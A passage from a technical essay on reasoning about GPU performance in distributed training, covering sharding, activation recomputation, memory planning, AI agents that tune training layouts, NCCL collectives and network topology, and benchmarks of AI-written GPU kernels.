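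In sharding, the GPUs form a grid, and each computes a *b* × *b* block of the *n* × *n* output. Each GPU needs a strip of *b* × *n* numbers from each input, or 4*bn* bytes in total, and performs 2*b*²*n* operations. The ratio is again *b*/2 operations per byte, or somewhat more because the GPU already holds part of each strip.

To reach the H100's balance point for main memory, *b* has to be about 590. A tile of that size would take 1.4 MB at 4 bytes per number, but an SM has only 256 KB of registers. Kernel engineers instead use smaller tiles and assign neighboring tiles to neighboring SMs, so that the SMs share input slices through the GPU's cache. For example, 128 SMs with tiles of 128 × 256 can cover a region of 1,024 × 4,096. If the cache serves all repeated reads, the intensity for main memory is about 820.

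The similarity ends when the number of GPUs changes. A kernel engineer can keep the same tile size on a chip with more SMs, but adding GPUs makes each shard smaller. For a 16,384 × 16,384 output, going from 4 GPUs to 64 reduces *b* from 8,192 to 2,048. Even if NVLink connected all 64, the intensity would fall from above the link's balance point to well below it.

Shards also differ from tiles in that a shard may be the only copy of its data, so a GPU that needs it depends on another GPU to provide it. A tile is a temporary copy, and any SM can read the original from main memory at any time. If one layer doesn't split its output the way the next layer expects, the GPUs also have to exchange data between the two layers. Neither problem arises in a kernel benchmark task with fixed inputs on one GPU.

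### Two kinds of recomputation

Attention compares every token with every other token and produces a large matrix of scores. FlashAttention computes the scores in tiles and uses each tile without storing it in main memory. The backward pass needs the scores again, so the kernel recomputes them from the inputs and a few saved statistics for each row.

A roofline calculation shows why the extra work saves time. For 8,192 tokens, the scores of one attention head take up 134 MB in bf16. Writing them to main memory and reading them back once would take an H100 at least 80 microseconds. If each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix arithmetic to recompute the scores takes 17 microseconds, and the exponentials take about as long. The matrix arithmetic is 64 operations per byte of traffic avoided, far below the balance point of 295.

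Training engineers also recompute activations. They store only a layer's input, rather than all of its intermediate results, and run the layer's forward pass again during the backward pass. The same calculation gives the opposite result here, with recomputing much slower than reading. Recomputing each output of a matrix multiplication with an inner dimension of 8,192 takes 16,384 operations and avoids 4 bytes of traffic. That is 4,096 operations per byte, about 14 times the balance point.

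Engineers recompute layers to free memory, even though it adds computation. If they recompute every layer, training takes 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The lower bound for Fan and colleagues' job would rise from 7.0 to 9.3 seconds. GPUs running at 60% of their peak would have an MFU of 45%, because MFU excludes recomputed work.

The roofline model can estimate the time that recomputing activations adds, but not the benefit of the memory it saves, because the model has no term for memory capacity. With tensor parallelism, rerunning a layer may also repeat its collectives, which recomputation inside a single-GPU kernel does not do. An engineer who knew only that recomputation makes attention faster could easily be wrong about its effect on a training step.

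### Whether kernel scores measure this reasoning

A model that can reason well about one GPU's limits would probably need to learn only a few more terms to reason about a cluster's. But a model can write fast kernels without predicting their speed, because it can measure it instead.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark around the roofline. It has 235 problems from 124 AI models, including 46 backward passes, and scores each kernel on a single B200. NVIDIA's tool SOLAR calculates a "speed-of-light" time for each problem, which is the roofline bound on the assumption that the kernel fuses operations and avoids unnecessary traffic. If *s* is this time, *b* the time of an optimized baseline and *k* the time of the submitted kernel, the score is

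(*b* − *s*) / ((*k* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a bound of 50, a 60-microsecond kernel scores 0.83. This score is more informative than a speedup. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between kernels' speedups over PyTorch and their distance from the bound. But SOLAR does the roofline analysis, so an agent can get a high score without doing its own.

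The system that led three of the benchmark's four leaderboards on November 11, 2026 relied on large-scale search. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, all with Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a controller agent reads an archive of the correct kernels so far, chooses one to build on and suggests a change. Another agent makes the change and times the result on a B200. Programs outside the model check whether the kernel is correct. On the three leaderboards' 209 problems, the final kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline. The leaderboard scores were 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91.

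Much of this success came from making more attempts. Qu and colleagues compared an earlier version of the controller with a simple coded rule for choosing which kernel to build on. Given equal time, the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Given equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. The agents profiled fewer than 2% of their kernels, and making them read reference material on kernel design did not measurably help. The agents could look up the speed-of-light times in the archive.

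But the comparison doesn't show that the agents lacked understanding, because Claude wrote the kernels in both versions and the coded rule replaced only the controller's choices. The working kernels also had a median length of about 7,000 lines, and most of the kernels used features specific to the B200's generation of chips, so blind search is unlikely to have produced them.

Some agents did diagnose hardware problems. On one problem, an agent rewrote the attention part of a kernel to use newer hardware features, and the kernel's speedup over the baseline fell from 9.7 to 1.5 times. The next agent found that the new code needed more registers than were available and was using slower memory for the rest. Its fix raised the speedup to 7.1 times. A third agent combined the new attention code with the fastest kernel so far and reached 14.0 times, a record for that problem.

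CompoundingKernel is therefore good evidence that Claude can write and repair advanced GPU code when it can test many versions. The experiments compared search methods and did not score predictions, so they are weak evidence that Claude can predict how fast a version will run.

Other systems make more use of hardware analysis. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won one track of a kernel contest with a fully autonomous agent that had access to a profiler. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, had a language model write a roofline analysis of each problem to guide the search. Even though each kernel was easy to measure, this analysis raised GPT-5-mini's average speedup over PyTorch on 59 KernelBench problems from 1.27 to 1.56 times with the same number of attempts. Stopping work on kernels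 that were close to the roofline limit or no longer improving saved 19–43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

In *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to estimate the operations and memory traffic of GPU kernels without running them. The 179 test cases combined five families of kernels with different GPUs, programming systems and code variants. Given the source code and compiled instructions, the models correctly identified whether arithmetic or memory limited the kernel's speed in 78–92% of attempts. A simple rule that ignored the code was right 73% of the time. The models' estimates of arithmetic intensity were within a factor of 1.2 of the measured value in only 26–32% of attempts. The researchers left out some stronger models, including Claude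 Opus 5, because of cost, so the best models may do better.

The models had the most difficulty estimating memory traffic. They estimated the number of operations to within a factor of 1.2 in 59–88% of attempts, but estimated traffic that closely in only 36–40%. One program moved about 150 MB on an A100 or H100 and 290 MB on an A10, a smaller GPU. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically within 10% on the first two and a third too low on the A10. Applying the roofline to known numbers seems much easier. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* (2025), the best models identified the limit correctly every time when they had profiling data.

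A model that predicts memory traffic poorly could still estimate the minimum time for a collective well. The number of bytes in an all-reduce, for example, follows from the size of the arrays, the number of ranks and the algorithm, so an engineer can calculate it without guessing what a cache will do. Overlap, waiting and contention are harder to calculate from specifications, and single-GPU kernels give a model little practice with them.

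## Planning memory and the split of a model across devices

A fast layout is useless if it doesn't fit in memory. Each GPU in the running example has 80 GB, and the engineer must decide what each one stores before the job can start. This decision also determines most of the communication between GPUs, so engineers plan memory and speed together.

### Weights, gradients and optimizer state

At 16 bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, 140 GB of gradients and 840 GB of optimizer state, which here includes the master copy of the weights. The table gives each GPU's share in gigabytes when 64 GPUs train the model.

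| Layout | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 140 | 140 | 840 | 1,120 |
| Optimizer state sharded | 140 | 140 | 13.1 | 293 |
| Optimizer state and gradients sharded | 140 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 155 |
| Everything sharded | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| 8-way tensor, 4 pipeline stages, 2 copies | 4.4 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 35 |

Sharding only the optimizer state leaves 293 GB on each GPU. Adding GPUs would not solve this, because each one would still store all the weights and gradients, which take 280 GB. The engineer has to split the weights too. Full sharding reduces each GPU's share to 17.5 GB. With 8-way tensor parallelism and 4 pipeline stages, 32 GPUs hold one copy of the model and each stores 35 GB. The two copies can also divide the optimizer state between them, which lowers each GPU's share to 21.9 GB.

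Larger models have the same problem. *Memory* budgets the training of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on H100s and finds that the job needs more than 100 times the memory of one GPU. Sharding the optimizer state and spreading the experts across GPUs are not enough. Full sharding would leave the job either out of memory or waiting for communication, so the plan adds pipeline parallelism.

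The figure of 16 bytes depends on the software, so an engineer has to check what the framework stores. Hugging Face's training framework keeps gradients in 32-bit precision, which adds 4 bytes per parameter and raises the total to 1,400 GB. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool from AMD that counts 14 bytes, because it allows 2 bytes instead of 4 for one of Adam's running averages.

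### Activations, micro-batches and pipeline depth

Activations are harder to estimate because they depend on the input. For a transformer that recomputes nothing, Hugging Face gives their size in bytes as

*L* × *s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*)

In the formula, *L* is the number of layers, *s* the sequence length, *b* the number of sequences, *h* the hidden dimension (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and *a* the number of attention heads. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 64 heads, so one sequence of 8,192 tokens needs about 1,900 GB of memory. The formula assumes an older layer design, so this figure is only an estimate.

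The second term in the brackets, for the attention scores, accounts for 90% of this. FlashAttention doesn't store the scores, which leaves about 183 GB. One kernel can therefore determine whether a training job is practical, and an engineer who knows what the kernel stores will plan memory better.

Under full sharding, each GPU processes whole sequences, and even 183 GB of activations is too much for it to hold. If the engineer recomputes every layer, the stored inputs take about 10.7 GB and the layer being recomputed takes another 2.3 GB. Adding the 17.5 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state brings the total to 30.5 GB. If the engineer sets aside 15 GB for everything else, the remaining 34.5 GB can hold the full activations of about 16 of the 80 layers, which cuts the extra arithmetic from recomputation by about a fifth.

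Gradient accumulation keeps activation memory from growing with the batch size. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on one micro-batch, adds the gradients to a running total and frees the activations before it starts the next. A job with 128 sequences per step then needs no more activation memory than one with 64.

With pipeline parallelism, several micro-batches are in progress at once. The usual schedule is one-forward-one-backward (1F1B), in which each stage alternates between forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. The first stage must keep a micro-batch's activations until its gradients come back from the last stage. With 4 stages, the first stage holds activations from 4 micro-batches for a quarter of the layers, which take as much memory as one micro-batch's activations for the entire model. Adding stages therefore reduces the memory each GPU needs for weights,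 gradients and optimizer state, but not the memory the first stage needs for activations.

Tensor parallelism does reduce activation memory if its ranks also split the sequence for operations that each would otherwise run in full. With 8-way tensor parallelism, 4 stages and micro-batches of one sequence, a first-stage GPU stores 183/8 ≈ 23 GB of activations. Adding the 35 GB from the table gives 58 GB, so the job fits without recomputation. A last-stage GPU stores only about 6 GB of activations because it finishes each micro-batch right away. With micro-batches of two sequences, a first-stage GPU would need 81 GB and run out of memory.

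The engineer can also give each GPU two smaller, separate groups of layers, called virtual stages. With 64 micro-batches and 4 stages, this cuts idle time from 4.5% to 2.3% of the step. But it also multiplies activation memory by 1.375, according to a formula that Raina and colleagues use, so the first stage would need about 66 GB.

Raina and colleagues compared schedules for a 7-billion-parameter model split into 8 stages. Relative to 1F1B, virtual stages raised throughput by 9% and memory use by 32%. A "zero-bubble" schedule was 13% faster and used only 2% more memory. It postpones calculating weight gradients, which no other stage needs, until the device would otherwise be idle. The most memory-efficient schedule used 27% less memory but was 12% slower.

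Several smaller items also have to fit:

- CUDA's own kernels typically take 1–2 GB, according to Hugging Face.
- With full sharding, each GPU needs about 1.7 GB to hold one layer's gathered weights, and twice that if it fetches the next layer early.
- Unless a fused kernel avoids it, calculating the loss needs a 32-bit score for each of Llama 3's 128,256 vocabulary entries at every token, or 4.2 GB per sequence.
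- Fragmentation leaves free memory in pieces that are too small to use.

The last item is hard to calculate in advance. Fan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's recipe for GPT-OSS-20B fitted in memory with NVIDIA's artificial benchmark data, but with real text it fitted only after they changed a setting in PyTorch's memory allocator. A short test can also mislead because PyTorch usually creates Adam's running averages at the end of the first step, so a job can finish that step and run out of memory in the next.

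### Choosing among layouts that fit

Both full sharding and the mixed layout fit the running example, so the choice depends on speed. Full sharding has no pipeline idle time, but the GPUs exchange data three times per micro-batch, twice for weights and once for gradients. In each exchange, a node receives about 123 GB from the other nodes, which takes 0.31 seconds at 400 GB/s. The three exchanges take 0.9 seconds per micro-batch. The arithmetic takes at least 3.5 seconds, long enough to hide the exchanges if the overlap works well. On this estimate, full sharding is a reasonable choice.

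NVIDIA's recipe uses 4-way tensor parallelism and 8 pipeline stages, but AMD's published recipe for the same model on 64 MI325X GPUs uses only full sharding. Raina and colleagues also found full sharding alone to be the best choice. Each MI325X has 256 GB of memory, so AMD's engineers had less reason to split the activations.

For Mixtral 8×22B, a mixture-of-experts model, Raina and colleagues count about 160 ways to divide 64 GPUs among tensor, pipeline, expert and context parallelism. Choices such as micro-batch size, recomputation and schedule raise this to around 10,000 configurations, and only a few are fast and fit in memory. Underestimating activations by 4 bytes per element can crash a job. In one layout on AMD's GPUs, activations take 198 GB per GPU and everything else takes 79 GB, so an engineer who counted only bytes per parameter would miss most of the memory.

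### Memory in kernel tasks

Kernel engineers also plan memory, but usually only the few hundred kilobytes of registers and shared memory inside an SM. In a benchmark task, the reference program already fits on the GPU, so nobody has to decide where to store the weights or what to discard.

KernelBench's score doesn't include memory use, so a model can use more memory to gain speed without losing points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured memory use in *KernelBench-Verified* by recording the peak GPU memory that each program allocated during one forward pass. They ran seven models on H200 GPUs and took the fastest correct program from five attempts at each problem. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, used more memory than PyTorch in 28% of its correct programs.

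The results were worse on larger problems. GPT-5.5 used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single-operation problems, 64% of the short sequences and 36% of the whole networks. On whole networks, its correct programs needed about 14% more memory on average. A good speed score can therefore come with higher memory use. GPT-5.5 might still be able to save memory, since the models were not optimizing for it and the researchers chose the fastest attempts.

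In the fully sharded layout above, keeping one layer's activations takes about 2.15 GB more than recomputing them. If a new kernel needed an extra 4.3 GB of temporary space, the engineer would have to recompute two more layers, which would add 0.8% to the arithmetic in the step. If the kernel sped up the step by less than that, the step would be slower overall.

### ATTUNE's search

ATTUNE, the Amazon system that tuned the 70B job, plans memory and layout together. It starts from a working recipe and a GPU-hour budget. The operator fixes the model, data, sequence length, batch size and number format, and the agent can change almost any other setting in the training framework. It can split the model differently, recompute or offload activations, and switch between existing kernels, but it can't write new kernels or change the framework's code.

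The agent is Claude, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It works from a guide containing instructions, scripts and a catalog of what each setting did in past tuning campaigns. Under the guide's instructions, the agent should read the code behind a setting before using it. It should first try a new layout with memory-saving options off, and if the job runs out of memory, turn them back on and try again before ruling the layout out. Ordinary programs outside the agent launch the jobs, track the budget and block repeat runs of the same recipe, so the agent has to diagnose a failure instead of just retrying.

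Fan and colleagues tested ATTUNE on two sets of public recipes. It made the four NVIDIA benchmark recipes in the first set 7–26% faster. The second set covered four models that the researchers had not used while developing ATTUNE. They moved these recipes to Amazon's software and ran three campaigns on each. Each campaign had a budget equal to 30 test runs of the starting recipe, with 14 steps per run. The average gains were 164% for MiniMax-M2, 34% for GLM-4.5, 7% for Llama 3.1 405B and nothing for Mixtral 8×22B.

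The large gains came from improving recipes written for other conditions. MiniMax-M2's recipe was for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs and kept the optimizer state in CPU memory. All three campaigns moved the optimizer state to the GPUs and used more pipeline stages, so each GPU stored fewer layers. GLM-4.5's recipe was for H100s, but the tests used B200s, which have more than twice the memory. Vendors had already tuned the Llama and Mixtral recipes for the hardware in the test, and ATTUNE found little to improve.

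Amazon also uses ATTUNE for the models behind a production advertising product. On nine jobs that Amazon's experts had already tuned, throughput per GPU rose 1.7-fold on average. The largest increase was 3.9-fold, for a 397-billion-parameter model. The new recipe for that model stopped offloading to CPU memory, added virtual stages and ran on half the GPUs. The researchers had developed ATTUNE on these same models, so the gains may be higher than they would be for new ones. Still, AI agents are doing useful layout work in production.

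### Comparison with other search methods

Fan and colleagues ran four other tuners on MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.5 with the same GPU-hour budgets. OptiCo, another system based on language models, can change only 11 settings. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next trial. Another version of it adds a filter that estimates memory use and skips recipes that shouldn't fit. The table shows averages over three campaigns. Failed launches are those that ran out of memory, hung or crashed.

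| Tuner | MiniMax-M2 gain | Failed launches | GLM-4.5 gain | Failed launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 23% | 34% | 24% |
| OptiCo | 22% | 24% | 0% | 19% |
| Bayesian optimization | 47% | 53% | 2% | 39% |
| Bayesian optimization with memory filter | 56% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Random search | 33% | 67% | 8% | 51% |

The memory filter almost eliminated failed launches but hardly improved the final recipes. Most of the recipes it let through for GLM-4.5 were too slow to be worth finishing. So a good memory estimate saves time, but the tuner also has to predict which of the layouts that fit in memory will be fast.

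ATTUNE did this with about half as many GPU-hours as the other tuners. The comparison is small, with three campaigns per tuner, and one random search on GLM-4.5 gained 23%, slightly more than ATTUNE's worst campaign. OptiCo's short list of settings does not explain its failure on that model, because the list included a layout within 2% of ATTUNE's best that OptiCo never tried.

In a separate test on two smaller models, Fan and colleagues removed parts of ATTUNE. Without the guide, the average gain fell from 88% to 67% on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 49% to 43% on Nemotron-3-Nano, and half of the launches failed. So Claude could find most of the improvement by itself, but it wasted more runs. Limiting the agent to OptiCo's 11 settings cut the GLM-4.7-Flash gain to 18%, because those settings don't include turning off CPU offloading. The limit made no significant difference on Nemotron-3-Nano.

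### A layout that ran out of memory and then won

ATTUNE's best GLM-4.5 campaign shows why memory and speed are hard to plan separately. The starting recipe used 2-way tensor parallelism and 8 pipeline stages. The agent turned off tensor parallelism to reduce communication, and the job ran out of memory. The agent decided that the layout needed more stages and tried 16, but the job ran out of memory again. Adding stages reduces the weights, gradients and optimizer state on each GPU, but the problem was activations. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU had to store them for whole sequences.

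The agent then kept the 16 stages and recomputed every layer. The job fit in memory and ran 47% faster than with the starting recipe. The final recipe added virtual stages and ran 55% faster than the starting recipe.

The agent had predicted that recomputation would add little time because the GPUs were often idle between kernels. The starting recipe's MFU of only 7.2% supports this, since it means the required arithmetic would take 7.2% of the step at peak speed. Recomputation adds a third of that, or 2.4% of the step, though it really takes longer because kernels don't reach peak speed. In the tuned 70B job, computation takes nearly the entire step, so switching from no recomputation to full recomputation could make such a job up to a third slower.

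In the other two GLM-4.5 campaigns, the agent never tried this combination, despite the guide's instruction to retry with memory-saving options, and the gains were only 22% and 25%. In one of them, the agent had followed an incorrect catalog entry about turning off tensor parallelism. Fan and colleagues now want to enforce the most important search rules in code because the agent doesn't reliably follow them.

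### Wrong lessons and undetected faults

Agents wrote the catalog's lessons during earlier campaigns. When Fan and colleagues checked 155 of them against the records, 31 were wrong, 11 had no support and 8 relied on a single model or campaign. Another 34 needed rewriting, and the remaining 71 were correct and general. People now review each lesson before it enters the catalog.

Claude's knowledge was unreliable too. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5, without the guide, about 106 entries in the corrected catalog. It knew 19 fully and 59 partly, and contradicted 27. For example, it expected a large combined gain from settings that fuse operations or overlap communication, but in Amazon's tests they made no difference or slowed the job down. Someone with measurements from a real cluster can correct such beliefs, but single-GPU kernel tasks don't provide those measurements.

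A faster recipe can also change what the model learns. One setting that appears to affect only communication also turns off 32-bit accumulation of gradients. Before a launch, ATTUNE runs a program that compares the new settings with the original ones and refuses known harmful changes, including changes to any of 182 listed arguments. After the run, ATTUNE rejects the recipe if the loss at the first step differs from the original by more than 5%.

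In tests, these checks passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 harmful configurations and all 5 code faults in the forward pass. They missed all 9 faults that mainly affected weight updates, such as skipping part of the gradient exchange between GPUs. The first-step loss is computed before any update, so most of these faults didn't change it. Comparing the size of the gradients didn't help either, because legitimate changes altered it by between −68% and +907%.

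This matters less for ATTUNE than for an agent that edits training code, because ATTUNE changes only settings. But a setting that nobody has listed as harmful could still cause a silent error of this kind. ATTUNE lists unfamiliar changes for a person to review, and Fan and colleagues recommend a full training run before production use. They trained with one of the tuned MiniMax-M2 recipes for 1,000 steps, and the loss matched the original's within normal variation. That is reassuring for one recipe, but real training runs can be hundreds of times longer.

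### Other layout tuners

Three other systems automate parts of the same work. In its developers' tests on three jobs on Google's TPU chips, *ASAP*'s first choice always matched the layout human experts had chosen. One of these layouts was already in its database. In another job, every chip held a full copy of the model and memory was the bottleneck. *ASAP* proposed splitting the model four ways, which raised throughput by 43%. This is good evidence that a language model can apply the principles of sharding, but three cases are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

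*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested CCL-Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a small program that chooses the configuration. On 16 A100s, CCL-Search tuned five settings for an 8-billion-parameter model in two training frameworks, TorchTitan and Megatron-LM. The best layout for TorchTitan used 4 pipeline stages and 4-way data parallelism. The same layout took 1.3 seconds per step in Megatron-LM, three times as long as Megatron-LM's own best layout, which used tensor parallelism instead of data parallelism. Layout knowledge from one framework may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same hardware.

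Raina and colleagues built a tuner that avoids most cluster runs. It measures one layer of each type on a single node, then calculates the communication and pipeline schedule for the full cluster. For a DeepSeek-V3 job on 1,024 GPUs, it estimated speed to within 4.7% of the measured value. When a language model used these estimates to search for a Mixtral 8×22B recipe, the memory calculation ruled out 7 of 30 candidates before they used any GPU time. The best recipe ran 27% faster than AMD's published one, but it used 8-bit arithmetic while AMD's used 16-bit, so better planning explains only part of the gain.

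Raina and colleagues also gave Claude Code their measuring tool but not their search procedure. By the tool's estimates, Claude's best recipe was about 9% slower than the full system's. Replacing the measurements with simulation caused a larger slowdown, about 27%. Accurate measurements therefore mattered more than the search procedure in this test.

### Kernel scores and layout tuning

Claude Opus 4.8, the one model in both kinds of test, was good at tuning layouts despite a mediocre kernel score. It ran all the ATTUNE campaigns on MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral. In the kernel tests by Zhang and colleagues, its correct programs averaged 53% of PyTorch's speed on single operations and 63% on whole networks, compared with 90% and 92% for GPT-5.5.

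The comparison is rough. In the kernel tests, the model got five independent attempts and no feedback, but ATTUNE gave it measurements after every run, a guide and a working recipe to start from. Fan and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5, so a model that writes better kernels might still have found better layouts.

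## Moving data between devices: collectives, wiring and coordination

Training engineers usually move weights, gradients and activations between GPUs by calling NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collectives, rather than writing that code themselves. They still need to know how the library moves data, because a cluster's wiring can make the same exchange several times slower, and a wrong call on one rank can stop the whole job.

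### How an all-gather proceeds

The simplest way to carry out an all-gather is to arrange the ranks in a ring. Suppose GPUs 1 to 4 hold blocks A to D, and each needs all four:

1. Each GPU sends its own block to the next GPU, so GPU 2 now has A and B.
2. Each GPU passes on the block it has just received. GPU 2 sends A to GPU 3 and receives D from GPU 1.
3. Each GPU passes on its latest block again. GPU 2 receives C and has all four.

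With *k* ranks, this takes *k* − 1 steps. A ring uses bandwidth well because every link is busy at every step and no GPU receives the same block twice. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NCCL divides each collective into several channels. Each channel runs on its own SM and can send data out of the node through a different network card. More channels can fill more links, but if the message is small, each channel's share becomes too small to use the network efficiently.

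A ring's main weakness is the fixed delay that each step adds. Hu and colleagues put this at about 6 microseconds in NCCL's high-bandwidth mode and 1 microsecond in a low-latency mode that reaches only 25–50% of peak bandwidth. With 64 ranks, the 63 steps add about 380 microseconds in the first mode or 63 in the second. This delay hardly matters when sending gigabytes of weights, but eight fast network cards could deliver 1 MB in about 3 microseconds, so for small messages nearly all the time is delay. *The Big Send-off* (2025) reports that all-gathers scaled very poorly on two supercomputers because the libraries offered only rings.

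Recursive doubling needs far fewer steps, only six for 64 ranks. Each rank swaps blocks with its neighbor, then both blocks with a rank two places away, then four blocks with a rank four places away, and so on. Jeaugey (2025), in *PAT*, explains why the method often performs worse than expected on large clusters. In the last step, every rank sends half of all the data to a very distant rank. This traffic crosses the upper levels of network switches, which often have less bandwidth, and fixed routes can force several transfers onto the same link. PAT, the algorithm Jeaugey developed for NCCL, contacts the most distant ranks first, while each rank has only one block to send.

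### The same collectives in the same order

A collective can finish only if every rank in the group calls it. According to NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, all the ranks must also use the same data type and number of elements, or the job may hang, crash or corrupt data. NCCL matches calls within a group by their order. If one rank skips an all-reduce, its next all-reduce is matched with the one the others are still waiting for. If the two arrays have the same size and type, the ranks add unrelated numbers and keep running.

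The order of collectives also matters across groups. A rank usually belongs to several groups, such as its tensor-parallel group and the group of all 64 ranks. Suppose GPU 0 starts collective A in one group and then B in another, while GPU 1 starts B first. According to NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator*, NCCL's kernels occupy the GPU while they wait for data. A on GPU 0 then waits for GPU 1 while B on GPU 1 waits for GPU 0, and they may deadlock, so that neither finishes.

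Pan (2023) shows that starting two collectives in a different order on different GPUs is sometimes harmless. If each GPU has enough resources to run both at once, both finish. They deadlock if they share a single queue, if resources run out, or if the program makes the GPU finish all earlier work before starting the second collective. So the same bug could pass a small test and later hang a large job. NCCL 2.26 added a setting that makes the GPU follow the order in which the CPU issues collectives, but NVIDIA still leaves it to the programmer to keep that order consistent.

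Keeping the order consistent is easy when every rank runs the same code on data of the same shape, but harder when the work depends on the data. For example, a model for text and images might run its image layers, and their collectives, only on ranks whose micro-batch contains an image.

Kernel engineers deal with a smaller version of this problem. Threads in a block wait for each other at barriers, and if one never arrives, the others can wait forever. But the code for all the threads is usually in one short file, and a test takes seconds. In a training job, the mismatched calls may come from different parts of a large framework, and it can be hard to find which rank made the wrong one.

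### Links inside a node and between nodes

In an 8-GPU H100 node, four switch chips connect the GPUs, and any GPU can communicate with any other at full NVLink speed, according to NVIDIA. One GPU can write directly into another's memory.

Traffic between nodes takes a longer path. The sending GPU puts the data in a buffer, and a CPU thread starts the transfer on a network card, which writes the data into a buffer on the other node. Hu and colleagues note that NCCL lets the card read GPU memory directly only if the card and the GPU connect to the same switch on the server's internal PCIe bus. Otherwise, the data first goes through the CPU's memory.

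NVIDIA's DGX H100, a standard 8-GPU server, has eight network cards for this traffic, one for each GPU. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* gives their speed as 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. The card numbers don't always match the GPU numbers. GPU 0 uses card mlx5_0, but GPU 1 uses mlx5_3, while mlx5_1 is a port for storage and management. An engineer who matched GPUs to cards by number would send some of the training traffic through the wrong network.

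Hu and colleagues planned to give formulas for the running time of NCCL's algorithms but dropped the idea because running time depends too much on details such as GPU placement. For example, four GPUs in one node have very different bandwidth and latency from four GPUs in separate nodes.

### Gathering 140 GB of weights

Suppose the 64 ranks in the running example gather all 140 GB of the model's weights. With full sharding they do this one layer at a time, but the total traffic is the same. Each GPU starts with 2.19 GB and each node with 17.5 GB, so each node has to receive the other 122.5 GB.

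Each byte has to enter a node only once, so the eight network cards can each bring in a different eighth of the data, or 15.3 GB, which takes 0.31 seconds at 50 GB/s. Meanwhile, the GPUs pass their parts to each other over NVLink. Each GPU receives 122.5 GB this way, which takes 0.27 seconds at 450 GB/s. The network is slightly slower, so it sets the total time. If the node had only one network card, all 122.5 GB would pass through it, and the gather would take 2.45 seconds.

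An engineer who forgot that GPUs can share data inside the node might reason that each GPU is missing 137.8 GB and has a 50 GB/s network card, so the gather takes 2.76 seconds. For a node with eight cards, this estimate is nine times too high. The three exchanges that full sharding needs per micro-batch would seem to take 8.3 seconds instead of 0.9. That is too long to overlap with the computation, so the engineer would probably reject a good layout. With one card per node, the exchanges really would take 7.4 seconds, and rejecting full sharding would be reasonable.

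A model could also get the right answer by wrongly treating all 64 GPUs as connected by NVLink. The gather would then take 137.8/450 = 0.31 seconds, the same as with eight cards per node, so a model that gave this answer may not have accounted for the network at all. Asking it about nodes with one card would reveal the mistake.

The roofline calculation in all these cases is bytes divided by bandwidth. An engineer who knows the topology can work out which bytes cross which link, and how many times, though this also depends on the algorithm, as the table shows. The times assume full bandwidth and no fixed delays.

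| Gathering 140 GB on 64 GPUs in 8 nodes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Minimum with eight cards per node | 0.31 |
| Rings that visit all GPUs in a node before moving on, eight cards | 0.34 |
| Recursive doubling with the farthest ranks first, eight cards | 0.58 |
| Minimum with one card per node | 2.45 |
| Recursive doubling with the nearest ranks first, eight cards | 2.5 |
| Ring that moves to another node at every hop, eight cards | 2.8 |

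The two versions of recursive doubling differ only in the order of the steps. If GPUs exchange data with the nearest ranks first, the three largest transfers, of 17.5, 35 and 70 GB per GPU, cross the network. Starting with the farthest ranks sends only 2.2, 4.4 and 8.8 GB per GPU across the network, and NVLink carries the large transfers. The mistaken estimate of 2.8 seconds would be correct for a badly ordered ring, as the last row shows. NCCL normally prevents this by building its rings from the topology it detects.

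Estimates of bytes transferred can also be wrong. Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, compared the usual formulas with measured traffic in Megatron-LM. The formula for data parallelism was very accurate, but those for tensor and expert parallelism underestimated traffic because they left out some of the overhead from synchronization and routing tokens to experts.

### ParallelKernelBench

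Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI models can write the code that moves data between GPUs. In June, Together AI and researchers at Stanford released ParallelKernelBench. Its 87 tasks come from real software, including training frameworks such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. For each task, the model receives a description of the hardware and a PyTorch program that calls NCCL, and must write a CUDA kernel that does the same work but moves data directly between GPUs over NVLink. All the tasks run inside one node.

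The table shows how many of the 87 tasks each model solved, and how many it solved with a kernel faster than the original program.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct, three attempts | Correct and faster, one attempt | Correct and faster, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 30 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 31 | 12 | 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
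| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

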